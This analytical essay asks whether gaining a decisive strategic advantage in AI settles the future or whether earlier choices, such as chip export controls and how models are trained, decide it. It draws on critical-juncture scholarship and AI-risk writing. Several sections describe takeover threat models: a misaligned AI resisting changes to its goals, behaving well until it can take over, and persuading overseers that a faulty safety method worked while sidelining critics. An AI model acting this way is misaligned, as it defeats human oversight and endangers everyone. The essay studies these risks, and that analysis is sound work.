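# Does a decisive strategic advantage in AI decide the future, or do earlier choices decide who gets it and how it is used?

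## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what makes a moment a juncture

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are great enough to let it achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on what might happen if machines surpassed human intelligence, and people now use it mostly when discussing advanced AI. The actor could be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or an AI system with its own goals.

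Suppose that an AI laboratory, or the government that controls it, becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it. Its systems could disarm other countries, or outproduce them until resistance became pointless. One actor would then have nearly all the say over the next century, which many actors used to share. A historian might still trace the outcome to an earlier year, such as when the laboratory bought more chips than its competitors or when a government decided to leave it alone, even though the moment of victory seems the natural choice. If choices like these had already made it close to certain who would win and what the winner would want, the victory itself settled very little.

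### A capacity, separate from its use

A decisive strategic advantage is relative to what others can do. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A holder can therefore lose the advantage even if its own technology doesn't change, because others may catch up or build defences. It may also be hard to tell when someone has gained the advantage, because the only conclusive test is a contest that the weaker side would have strong reasons to avoid.

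A decisive strategic advantage is defined by what its holder could do, so a holder may have one and not use it. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945, although the early arsenal was probably too small for world domination. The United States did not try to conquer anyone with it. Instead, it proposed a plan for international control, which, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council. According to the same account, Bostrom thinks that many of the things that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not hold back an artificial system. For example, most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might.

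A holder that fully exploited its advantage would create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A decisive strategic advantage need not produce a singleton, because its holder might decline to rule or might share its technology until the advantage was gone. A singleton could also, in principle, arise from a treaty among equals, without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage.

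### Critical junctures

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether short, dramatic periods or earlier causes explain how regimes and institutions turn out. In *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, Collier and Munck (2022) trace the field to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's 1967 study of European party systems, and before that to Max Weber's image of historical "switchmen" who choose the tracks that later events follow.

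In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later. During a juncture, the economic, cultural and organisational pressures that normally limit powerful people relax, so they have more options and more depends on which one they take.

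Their main example is Germany in January 1933, the month that ended with Hitler becoming chancellor. According to the historian Henry Turner, a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military regime was. The army could have kept public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. The result depended on about a dozen men, and Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to choose. Their decisions that month led to a regime that lasted twelve years.

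Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a juncture need not produce any change. If people seriously considered a different path and narrowly rejected it, the period was still a juncture, a near miss. So a laboratory that gained a decisive strategic advantage and then gave it up would have passed through a juncture, even if the world afterwards looked much as it had before. They also distinguish junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, a slowly growing cause crosses a threshold and the outcome changes fast, but choices made at that moment don't matter much more than choices made in the preceding years. If an actor's power grew steadily for a decade until nobody could resist it, crossing that threshold could be dramatic without being a juncture, at least as regards who ends up dominant.

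When two historians each have a favourite juncture for the same outcome, some way of comparing them is useful. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

$$C = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, $P_1$ is its probability afterwards, $T_0$ is the length of the juncture, and $T_1$ is the time from its end to the outcome. The score is high when the choices raised the probability a lot, left it close to 1, and took little time compared with the time until the outcome. For example, a decision made years before an outcome might raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, while one made hours before might raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. The fraction on the left is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, so the early decision scores about seven times as high before time is taken into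 account.

They do not intend anyone to calculate such scores in earnest, since nobody can put precise probabilities on history, but the formula is still a good guide to what people disagree about. For AI, it also implies, oddly, that the length of the juncture hardly matters. If the effects lasted a million years, the time term would be 13.8 for a juncture of one year and 12.2 for a juncture of five. Differences in score would depend almost entirely on how open the outcome was before the choice and how nearly certain it was after.

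The early choice that matters can be an obscure one. Capoccia and Kelemen ask what turned the European Community's treaties into something like a constitution. The best-known explanation is two rulings of the European Court of Justice, in 1963 and 1964, which established that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides national law. Capoccia and Kelemen point instead to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which let national courts refer questions of European law to the Court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect. Once it existed, cases flowed in, and a court with an interest in its own authority would probably have reached the same doctrines sooner or later. The rulings were necessary, but the judges' choice in those two years made little difference. This example offers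 a model for the view that the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage merely completes what earlier choices began. However, Capoccia and Kelemen only sketch it and leave a full study to others, and in their German example a very late choice mattered enormously.

### Critical antecedents

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons introduced the term "critical antecedent" in *Informative Regress* (2010) for a condition that exists before a juncture and combines with what happens during it to produce the long-run result. Cases with different critical antecedents therefore tend to have different outcomes after the same shock.

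An antecedent can weigh heavily on an outcome and still leave room for choice. Peru and Malaysia both inherited at independence a sharp political divide around their indigenous populations. In *The Indigenous Inheritance*, Slater and Soifer (2020) argue that this divide shaped which threats elites feared and which coalitions they formed. It made a strong state harder to build in nineteenth-century Peru, though still possible, and easier to build in Malaysia after the Second World War, though not guaranteed. Since an antecedent can have opposite effects in different places, there is reason to be wary of predicting the result of an AI race from who owned what beforehand.

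Scholars disagree about how much freedom people have at a juncture. Some make free choice part of the definition, while others, as Collier and Munck report, think that antecedents often shape junctures strongly and that the amount of freedom has to be determined case by case. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, also favors investigating how much freedom there was, and objects to any method that assumes that what happened had to happen. That seems right for AI too, where it is easy to assume either that the outcome is inevitable or that a few people will be free to do anything.

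The best reply to explaining an event purely by the conditions that preceded it is that favourable conditions can exist for a very long time without producing the event. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia gives the example of the British Reform Act of 1832, following the sociologist Thomas Ertman. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in national emergencies. Reform came only when a few politicians, including the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, made particular choices around 1830. The conditions explain why reform was possible, but not why it came then instead of fifty years earlier.

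Another difficulty is that every antecedent has antecedents of its own. The laboratory won because it had the most chips, it had the chips because investors backed it, and they backed it because of some earlier success. *Infinite Regress Stopping Rules* (2022) treats this as a problem of weighing nearer causes against more distant ones, and proposes four rules for when to stop. One is to stop at a cause that was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Having more chips rarely meets that standard, since a laboratory can have more chips and still lose.

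### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The effects of a juncture can fade. Dunning relays an objection by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson that if a path has three steps, each with a 0.8 chance of staying on it, the chance of staying on it to the end is only about a half. At 0.7 a step, it is about a third. Centuries of ordinary politics involve far more than three steps. Yet much of the concern about a decisive strategic advantage is that its effects might last as long as civilisation does, which would require the chance of leaving the path to become very small and stay small.

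The usual word for this is lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in*, which studies whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could make institutions extremely stable. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability. They apply the idea especially to values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors, who could previously have come to hold many different values, hold only some of them and are very unlikely to adopt the rest.

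On this definition the date of lock-in is the date at which uncertainty falls, which need not be a date on which anything visible happens. Lock-in could come well before a decisive strategic advantage, if only one contender had a real chance and everyone knew what it wanted. It could also come long after, if the holder spent decades making up its mind. (A fall in uncertainty is a fact about what one can predict, and differs both from what caused the outcome and from who could still have changed it.)

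In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill quotes the definition and calls it the best he knows, but he prefers not to rely on the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change their minds and reshape society, but never do. Defining lock-in as any state that persists with high probability doesn't help either. A loose reading of that definition includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, and a strict reading excludes a society confined to a narrow range of changing states, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill's clearest example is a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. In either case, the form of government might change a great deal afterwards, but which country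 became dominant could still matter for the very long run.

MacAskill calls an effect persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have occurred, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and changes the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. There is no sharp line between this and lock-in, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" fall in it are matters of degree. Thinking in degrees also makes it easier to hold a middling view. MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, which would make the century momentous but still leave most of the variance.

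### Who gets it, whether they use it, and for what

Capoccia and Kelemen warn that a period is a juncture only with respect to something specific. A crisis can remake a country's party system without changing its courts, for example. The same caution applies to claims such as "whoever wins the AI race decides the future", which involves at least three outcomes: who gets the advantage, whether the holder uses it, and what the holder uses it for. Each could be settled at a different time.

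Who gets the advantage depends heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. It also depends on the front-runner's lead, usually given as the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Diffusion shortens leads by spreading the leader's technology to others through publication, trade, copying, leaks and spying. An intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI systems, might lengthen leads, and perhaps turn a gap of a few months into one that no follower could close. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly describe junctures in general as shocks that magnify small existing differences. If an intelligence explosion would do the same, the small differences beforehand deserve most of the attention.

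The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may or may not use it, and can use it to different degrees. A government might conquer other countries, only forbid them to build comparable systems, negotiate a treaty from a position of strength, or wait. Turner asked whether the men of January 1933 really had options or whether the interests behind them had left them only one, and the same question applies to the holder of an AI advantage.

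How the holder uses a decisive strategic advantage depends on its aims, which can be much older than its power. In 1794 Paris adopted a rule that traffic should keep to the right, and Napoleon's conquests later carried the rule to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and parts of Spain and Italy. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might similarly spread its existing beliefs and practices. Or it might use its new security to reconsider them, in which case it would choose its aims after gaining the advantage.

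Turner's Germany shows that different outcomes can be settled at different times. In his account, full democracy was already doomed when January 1933 began, but the kind of dictatorship was still open, and the month was a juncture only for that. Someone could similarly argue that compute and early policy determine who gets the AI advantage years ahead, while its use stays undecided until the holder has it.

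## The case that the arrival of the advantage is the decisive moment

The argument that a decisive strategic advantage decides the future when it arrives begins with vetoes. A government that wants to remake the world today has to reckon with other governments, which can arm themselves, impose sanctions or go to war. A company has to reckon with regulators, competitors and its own staff. Each gets at most what the others will put up with. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would not have that problem. In steps:

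1. Before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage, others can block what any one actor tries to do with the world.
2. Once an actor has the advantage, nobody can block it.
3. The futures that the holder could choose differ enormously in value.
4. The holder can make its choice last.
5. So the holder's choice decides more than any earlier choice did.

The conclusion is about leverage, meaning how much an actor could change the outcome at a given time by choosing differently. Leverage isn't quite the same as deciding the outcome, because if everyone knew years ahead what the holder of the advantage would do, its freedom to do otherwise would change nothing. So the argument also assumes that the holder's choice is still open when the advantage arrives.

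In *Situational Awareness* (2024), which many people in technology and government read, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever controls superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds, will quite possibly have "enough power to seize control from pre-superintelligence forces". In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues collect statements like this and call the view behind them the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, and the leader's advantage then grows by itself. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as missile interceptors good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then disarm its rivals with little damage to itself and shut down their AI programmes. This assumes that the leader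 can control its own AI.

### How a front-runner gets out of reach

Whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares the length of this "takeoff" with the usual time gap between competing projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

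Bostrom estimates the usual gap from six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century. The second country was about 49 months behind the first with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Six cases are not many, and all required heavy engineering. Mathematical ideas may be a closer match for AI, and he finds gaps of years there too. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.

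Diffusion normally helps followers, who can copy what works. But Bostrom thinks a laboratory can fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders in front. It may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them, or may lack the platform they run on. The leader may also get better at stopping leaks, or start sabotaging its competitors. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

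One project can reach superintelligence well before another even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. After nine months, the leader's system reaches a crossover point, beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. It then needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve and the rival doesn't reach its own crossover until month fifteen, so the leader has three months to disable the rival. With these numbers, any lead of more than three months would let the leader finish before its rival's crossover. Five of the six historical gaps were longer than that, though two of them only by a month.

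The sudden acceleration comes from a simple model. Bostrom takes the rate of improvement to be the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Let $I$ be the system's capability and $c$ the constant effort from outside, and suppose that the difficulty falls as $1/I$, so that each advance makes the next one easier. Before the crossover, the outside effort does all the work:

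$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI$$

He sets $c$ so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows about a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and at 18 months it becomes infinite, so the assumptions have to fail before then. A follower on the same curve but six months behind would have reached only about 4 times its crossover level when the leader reached 1,000 times. Even a follower one month behind would be at about 25.

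Those ratios depend heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom also models the case where the difficulty stays constant and the system does all the work itself. Growth is then exponential, and a leader six months ahead stays ahead by the same factor. Both models are only illustrations, and in both the follower learns nothing from the leader. But they show that a lead in months is little guide to relative power without some view of how the difficulty changes.

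### Why a holder might go on to rule

Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations might hold back from taking over the world, as the United States held back during its nuclear monopoly. The more resources most people and states have, the less they value additional ones, so a state would not normally risk all its territory for a one in ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Many leaders also follow moral rules or act out a role, rather than trying to maximise anything. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes others wary of irreversible steps.

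Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and disenfranchise the rest, then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the other 25, and perhaps 20 of those 35 to the remaining 15. Everyone in the original group therefore has good reason to leave the rules alone.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might lack these restraints because it might value every additional unit of resources as much as the last, could better predict the results of a takeover, and would have no fellow conspirators if it were a single unified agent. A large enough technological lead would also make conquest easy for any holder. If one country could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, a first strike would be much more tempting than it was in the 1940s. That country might even persuade other populations to lay down their arms through extremely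 effective propaganda for global unity.

Humans who held the advantage would keep some of these restraints and lose others. Superintelligent advisers could reduce their uncertainty, and better weapons could reduce their losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end this dependence. AI would do much less to remove their moral scruples or their sense that they already have enough.

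In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects a holder that did want to rule to take the first workable opportunity, since rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one. That would keep the period of choice short, as a juncture requires. But Pimpale also proposes that the definition of the advantage include a plausible willingness to use it. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few might then give a decisive strategic advantage to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy, which would never release it. Under this definition, whether the holder will act is already partly settled by the time anyone counts as a holder. Bostrom's definition leaves that open, which suits the argument for the arrival better.

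### What the holder would be choosing between

The possible results differ enormously in value. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement, and Bostrom groups these together only because each could solve the world's major coordination problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, he names arms races among those problems, along with a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources at stake. He also names the case of a state, elite or individual that uses a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else. The same advantage could therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes or cause one.

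Some people hope for a milder outcome. Aschenbrenner's plan, as Amadori and colleagues quote it, is for the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that it will win but before it has won, partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and would accept limits on building such AI systems themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". At the other extreme, MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, worries about a dictator who tortures enemies for entertainment. He thinks whoever becomes a global dictator is unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator might still give up power or reflect carefully on how to use it.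 But people tend to improve their moral views when others argue with them, and a dictator can refuse to listen to opposing arguments.

Much of this variety is between possible holders. A sadist and a reluctant caretaker would use the same power very differently, but that does not mean that either has much of a choice to make. The argument holds only if the outcomes open to a single holder vary widely. Otherwise most of the difference in value depends on who wins, which may be clear long before anyone does.

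### Making the choice last

Past rulers could not control the future for long, because they died, their successors disagreed with them, and rebels, foreigners or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill, summarising Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how a dominant power could use AI to overcome these obstacles, for example to keep a certain constitution, perhaps a very complicated one, in force forever.

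The first step would be to align an AI system to the constitution, so that it understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it. The second would be to empower the system, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. The robots would refer disputes to the system and watch for anyone trying to build armed machines with other loyalties. The third would be to store copies of the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Because the enforcing AI systems would keep learning and their goals might drift, the last step would be to reload the original system from time to time and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme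 Court to interpret it.

Paper constitutions also outlive the people who write them, but their meaning changes as each generation of judges reads them differently. Storing the original system is supposed to prevent this. However, if that system misunderstood the constitution, every copy would preserve the misunderstanding, and checking later systems against the original would enforce it.

MacAskill expects the other sources of change to weaken too. A regime that designs most new minds can design them to approve of it, so it doesn't even need to spy on them. Once society has discovered nearly everything, new technology will stop upsetting the balance of power. A regime that rules the whole world has no foreign rivals. And rulers who can live indefinitely, or run as many copies of themselves as they like, don't need successors.

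The holder need not have all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably keep power for ten years, and uses that time to secure the next twenty, which it uses to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Despite the objection that a long chain of uncertain steps must eventually break, such a government could keep power indefinitely, but only if it kept reducing the risk of losing it, and fast enough. To take illustrative figures, if it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and halved that risk in each later one, its chance of never losing power would be about 81 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, it would almost certainly lose power in the end.

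AI enforcement does not require a single dominant power, though. A country could lock in its own institutions and keep a stable share of world power. MacAskill also thinks that two rivals could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. If technology favoured defence strongly enough, the existing division of resources might last indefinitely without a dominant power. Lasting commitments could therefore come before any decisive strategic advantage, or make one impossible, although MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a dominant power will emerge within decades of AGI.

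### When the holder is a misaligned AI

The argument is starker if the holder is an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. Bostrom writes in his preface that such a superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that "Our fate would be sealed." Its first chance to win would also be the first test of its values that nobody could repeat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base part of their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the difference between an AI that can take over and one that can't. Until an AI can take over, it is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Once a superintelligence can, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can safely test only the weaker system, but the stronger one will be in a different situation because it can take over and knows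 it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour proves little about how he would act with real power.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion of the book, an alignment researcher argues that developers will release a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last and with somewhat more responsibility. If these systems tended to scheme, the researcher says, the tendency should show up in growing failures well before any of them could take over. Others reply that a real opportunity to take over is hard to fake, so developers cannot test a system under the condition that matters most, however many failures they find and fix. The researcher accepts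 that AI systems might eventually be able to cause human extinction if they all turned malicious together, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much people can learn beforehand.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time that AI has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, people rely on the AI's motives rather than its weakness. They may not notice when this happens, and even if it goes well, a more powerful system may bring another critical try later. But having only one chance is frightening only if failure is fairly likely. Engineers, for example, landed people on the moon at the first attempt after learning what they needed from safer tests.

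Carlsmith also doubts that any single AI system will necessarily get such an advantage. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, no one system may ever be able to take over alone. But people might need powerful AI systems to keep one another in check, and those systems could take over if they all joined forces. Even without coordinating, many systems could seize power at around the same time, for example during a war. If the attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have more time to notice each one and recover. So there might be several decisive moments, or none with a clear date.

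A misaligned AI would be a very clear example of the loss of the veto, but it is weaker support for the idea that the future is decided when the advantage arrives. The AI's goals would come largely from training before it had the advantage. Gaining the advantage would be a point of no return, after which people would have lost most of their power to change the outcome, but the decisive mistake might have been made months or years earlier.

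### If the advantage builds up gradually

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, doubted in 2014 that AI was exceptional as a source of decisive strategic advantage, unless progress was very fast. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, another participant had argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could dominate the world without outproducing it. The team might only need to defeat the armies that mattered, or to steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that even if such a team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to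 have its assets taken by force than to start taking everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

The arithmetic depends on the starting budget. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need to become only a hundred times as productive to reach the same size as Christiano's team at 10,000 times. The point about confiscation is stronger because it doesn't depend on size. Until a company can defend itself against the state it operates in, that state still has a veto. This also suggests that the holder of the advantage is more likely to be a government, or a company with a government behind it, than a company acting alone.

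Someone else in the KatjaGrace discussion cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions, as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Critics pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to the conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, replied that an AI system could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which it was advising. He later argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress could give one actor a decisive advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of his key arguments importantly flawed and offered an improved version.

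People disagree about how gradual progress will be. Pimpale calls the takeoff suggested by current language models "slow" because it would take months to years, and concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than it seemed when people expected takeoff in days. But much of that range counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and in a moderate takeoff a decisive strategic advantage may or may not arise. Bostrom's example with the six-month lead is a moderate takeoff.

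A different worry is that the advantage may not arrive at any particular time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the United States would not become supreme merely by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because the gap in capabilities is what matters. If China always stayed nearly level, it would probably keep its power. Economic dominance can also build up gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if American output had grown at about 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, half its actual rate, the American economy would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. No single year would have decided that outcome.

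They also describe a toy economy in which growth keeps speeding up, so that output at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$. If one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on this curve, the ratio of their outputs is

$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

which is about 20 at $t = 1$ and about 150 at $t = 2$. The follower's position gets worse very fast, but the curve has no jump in it. Meanwhile the leader could be buying up minerals and power sites, filing patents on a huge scale, building in space or on the high seas, and shaping regulations in its own favour. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such steps could eventually make catching up practically impossible.

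Defenders of the arrival view can accept all this and reply that the boundary is real even if it is blurred. Others can resist the leader at the start of the curve but not at the end, and a ratio that grows more than sevenfold in each unit of time crosses the blurred part quickly. Bostrom makes a similar point with two cyclists on a steep hill. The one in front may be only a little ahead on the way up, but pulls away after the top, while the other is still climbing. This reply works if the leader pulls away much faster than governments and competitors can respond. If the leader needs ten years to go from strong to irresistible, the others lose their power to stop it gradually and still have some in each of those years.

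## The case that earlier choices settle the outcome

If most of the difference between a good future and a bad one depends on who gets a decisive strategic advantage, then the most important choices are the ones that determine who gets it. In the usual account, governments and chipmakers determine who has compute, which determines how fast a laboratory can do research, and therefore whether it leads and by how much. When AI becomes powerful enough to give someone a decisive strategic advantage, the leader gets it. What the leader then does with it depends on the institutions it already has and the AI systems it has already trained, so gaining the advantage would only complete a process that earlier choices began.

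Earlier choices settle the outcome only if a lead at each stage makes a lead at the next much more likely and whoever is behind has no good way to catch up later. It must also have been possible to choose differently, or something still earlier settled the outcome. Chip policy seems to meet that last condition. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced AI chips, China might well have built the first million-chip cluster.

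### From chips to the advantage

Export policy strongly affects who has compute, at least for a few years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if no AI chips reached China by sale or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip alone would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

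Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares strict enforcement of export controls with a more transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. If China's own chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China in 2030 under strict enforcement and 5 times as much under the transactional policy. If Chinese production grows quickly, the figures are 5 and 3. The policy Washington chooses now would therefore have much less effect on the American lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows quickly.

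Chip policy can settle the outcome only if the decisive period comes soon or the controls also hold back China's chip factories. McGuire (2025), a former American official who worked on AI policy, told Congress that controls on chipmaking equipment are the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition with China, because nobody can make advanced chips without machines from the United States and its allies. Controls also have to work in practice, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

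Compute affects the speed of research because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). As AI systems take over more of the research, compute also limits how many of them can work at once. This argument depends on compute being the main constraint on laboratories. If good ideas were scarcer than chips, a poorer laboratory with better researchers could keep up.

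Faster research produces a lead only if followers can't easily copy the results. One way to copy them is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A follower that can do this gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute without owning the chips. The leader therefore has to guard its discoveries better than laboratories do now, or move so fast that copies are out of date when they appear.

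The lead must also still be large enough when AI becomes powerful enough for someone to dominate the world with it. According to Rhodium, the fundamental question in the American debate is whether AI systems that build their own successors without human help would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, an early leader has to stay ahead through many more rounds of competition, and a rival could overtake it in any of them.

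Finally, earlier choices affect how the holder of a decisive advantage uses it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers make most of these choices before the model has power over anyone, so a misaligned model's aims would already be in place when it gained the advantage.

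For a human holder, such as a country, the corresponding earlier choices are those that shaped its laws, courts and customs. The argument works only if these still constrain the holder after it gains the advantage, and they might not. Once a president had a loyal automated army, the constitution that made the country seem like a safe holder could lose its force just when people were relying on it.

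### The point of no return

Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in 2020 without starting from chips. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argued that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to prevent it. The philosopher Toby Ord had made the same point about existential risks in general, arguing that plans should be based on when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

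Kokotajlo gives three examples in which it is too late to change the outcome, although no AI controls anything yet. In the first, a laboratory has safely contained a superhuman AI but doesn't know how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Even if the AIs then take years to gain control, the outcome is no longer in doubt. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that no government can slow them down. A political movement might have succeeded a few years earlier, when it would have faced less opposition. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes public debate so partisan that neither governments nor developers will take the risks seriously.

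Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the point of no return could come when a dangerous system is deployed, when it finishes training, or years before either. He thought it would quite likely come before world economic growth sped up noticeably, which many forecasters were using as the sign that AI had transformed the world.

His reason is that faster growth and loss of control may need different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might already be clever enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Wars can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

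A misaligned AI might win without a war. At least when Kokotajlo was writing, its opponents were a small group of researchers whom most governments ignored. The AI would win if governments kept ignoring them, because its position would improve with time. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it would only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked and that those asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, and the AI could support them. Several misaligned AIs with conflicting goals would still share an interest in sidelining the critics asking for safeguards. A company or government project that dismissed the risks could also sideline these critics without any scheming AI, by using its latest systems to win the argument.

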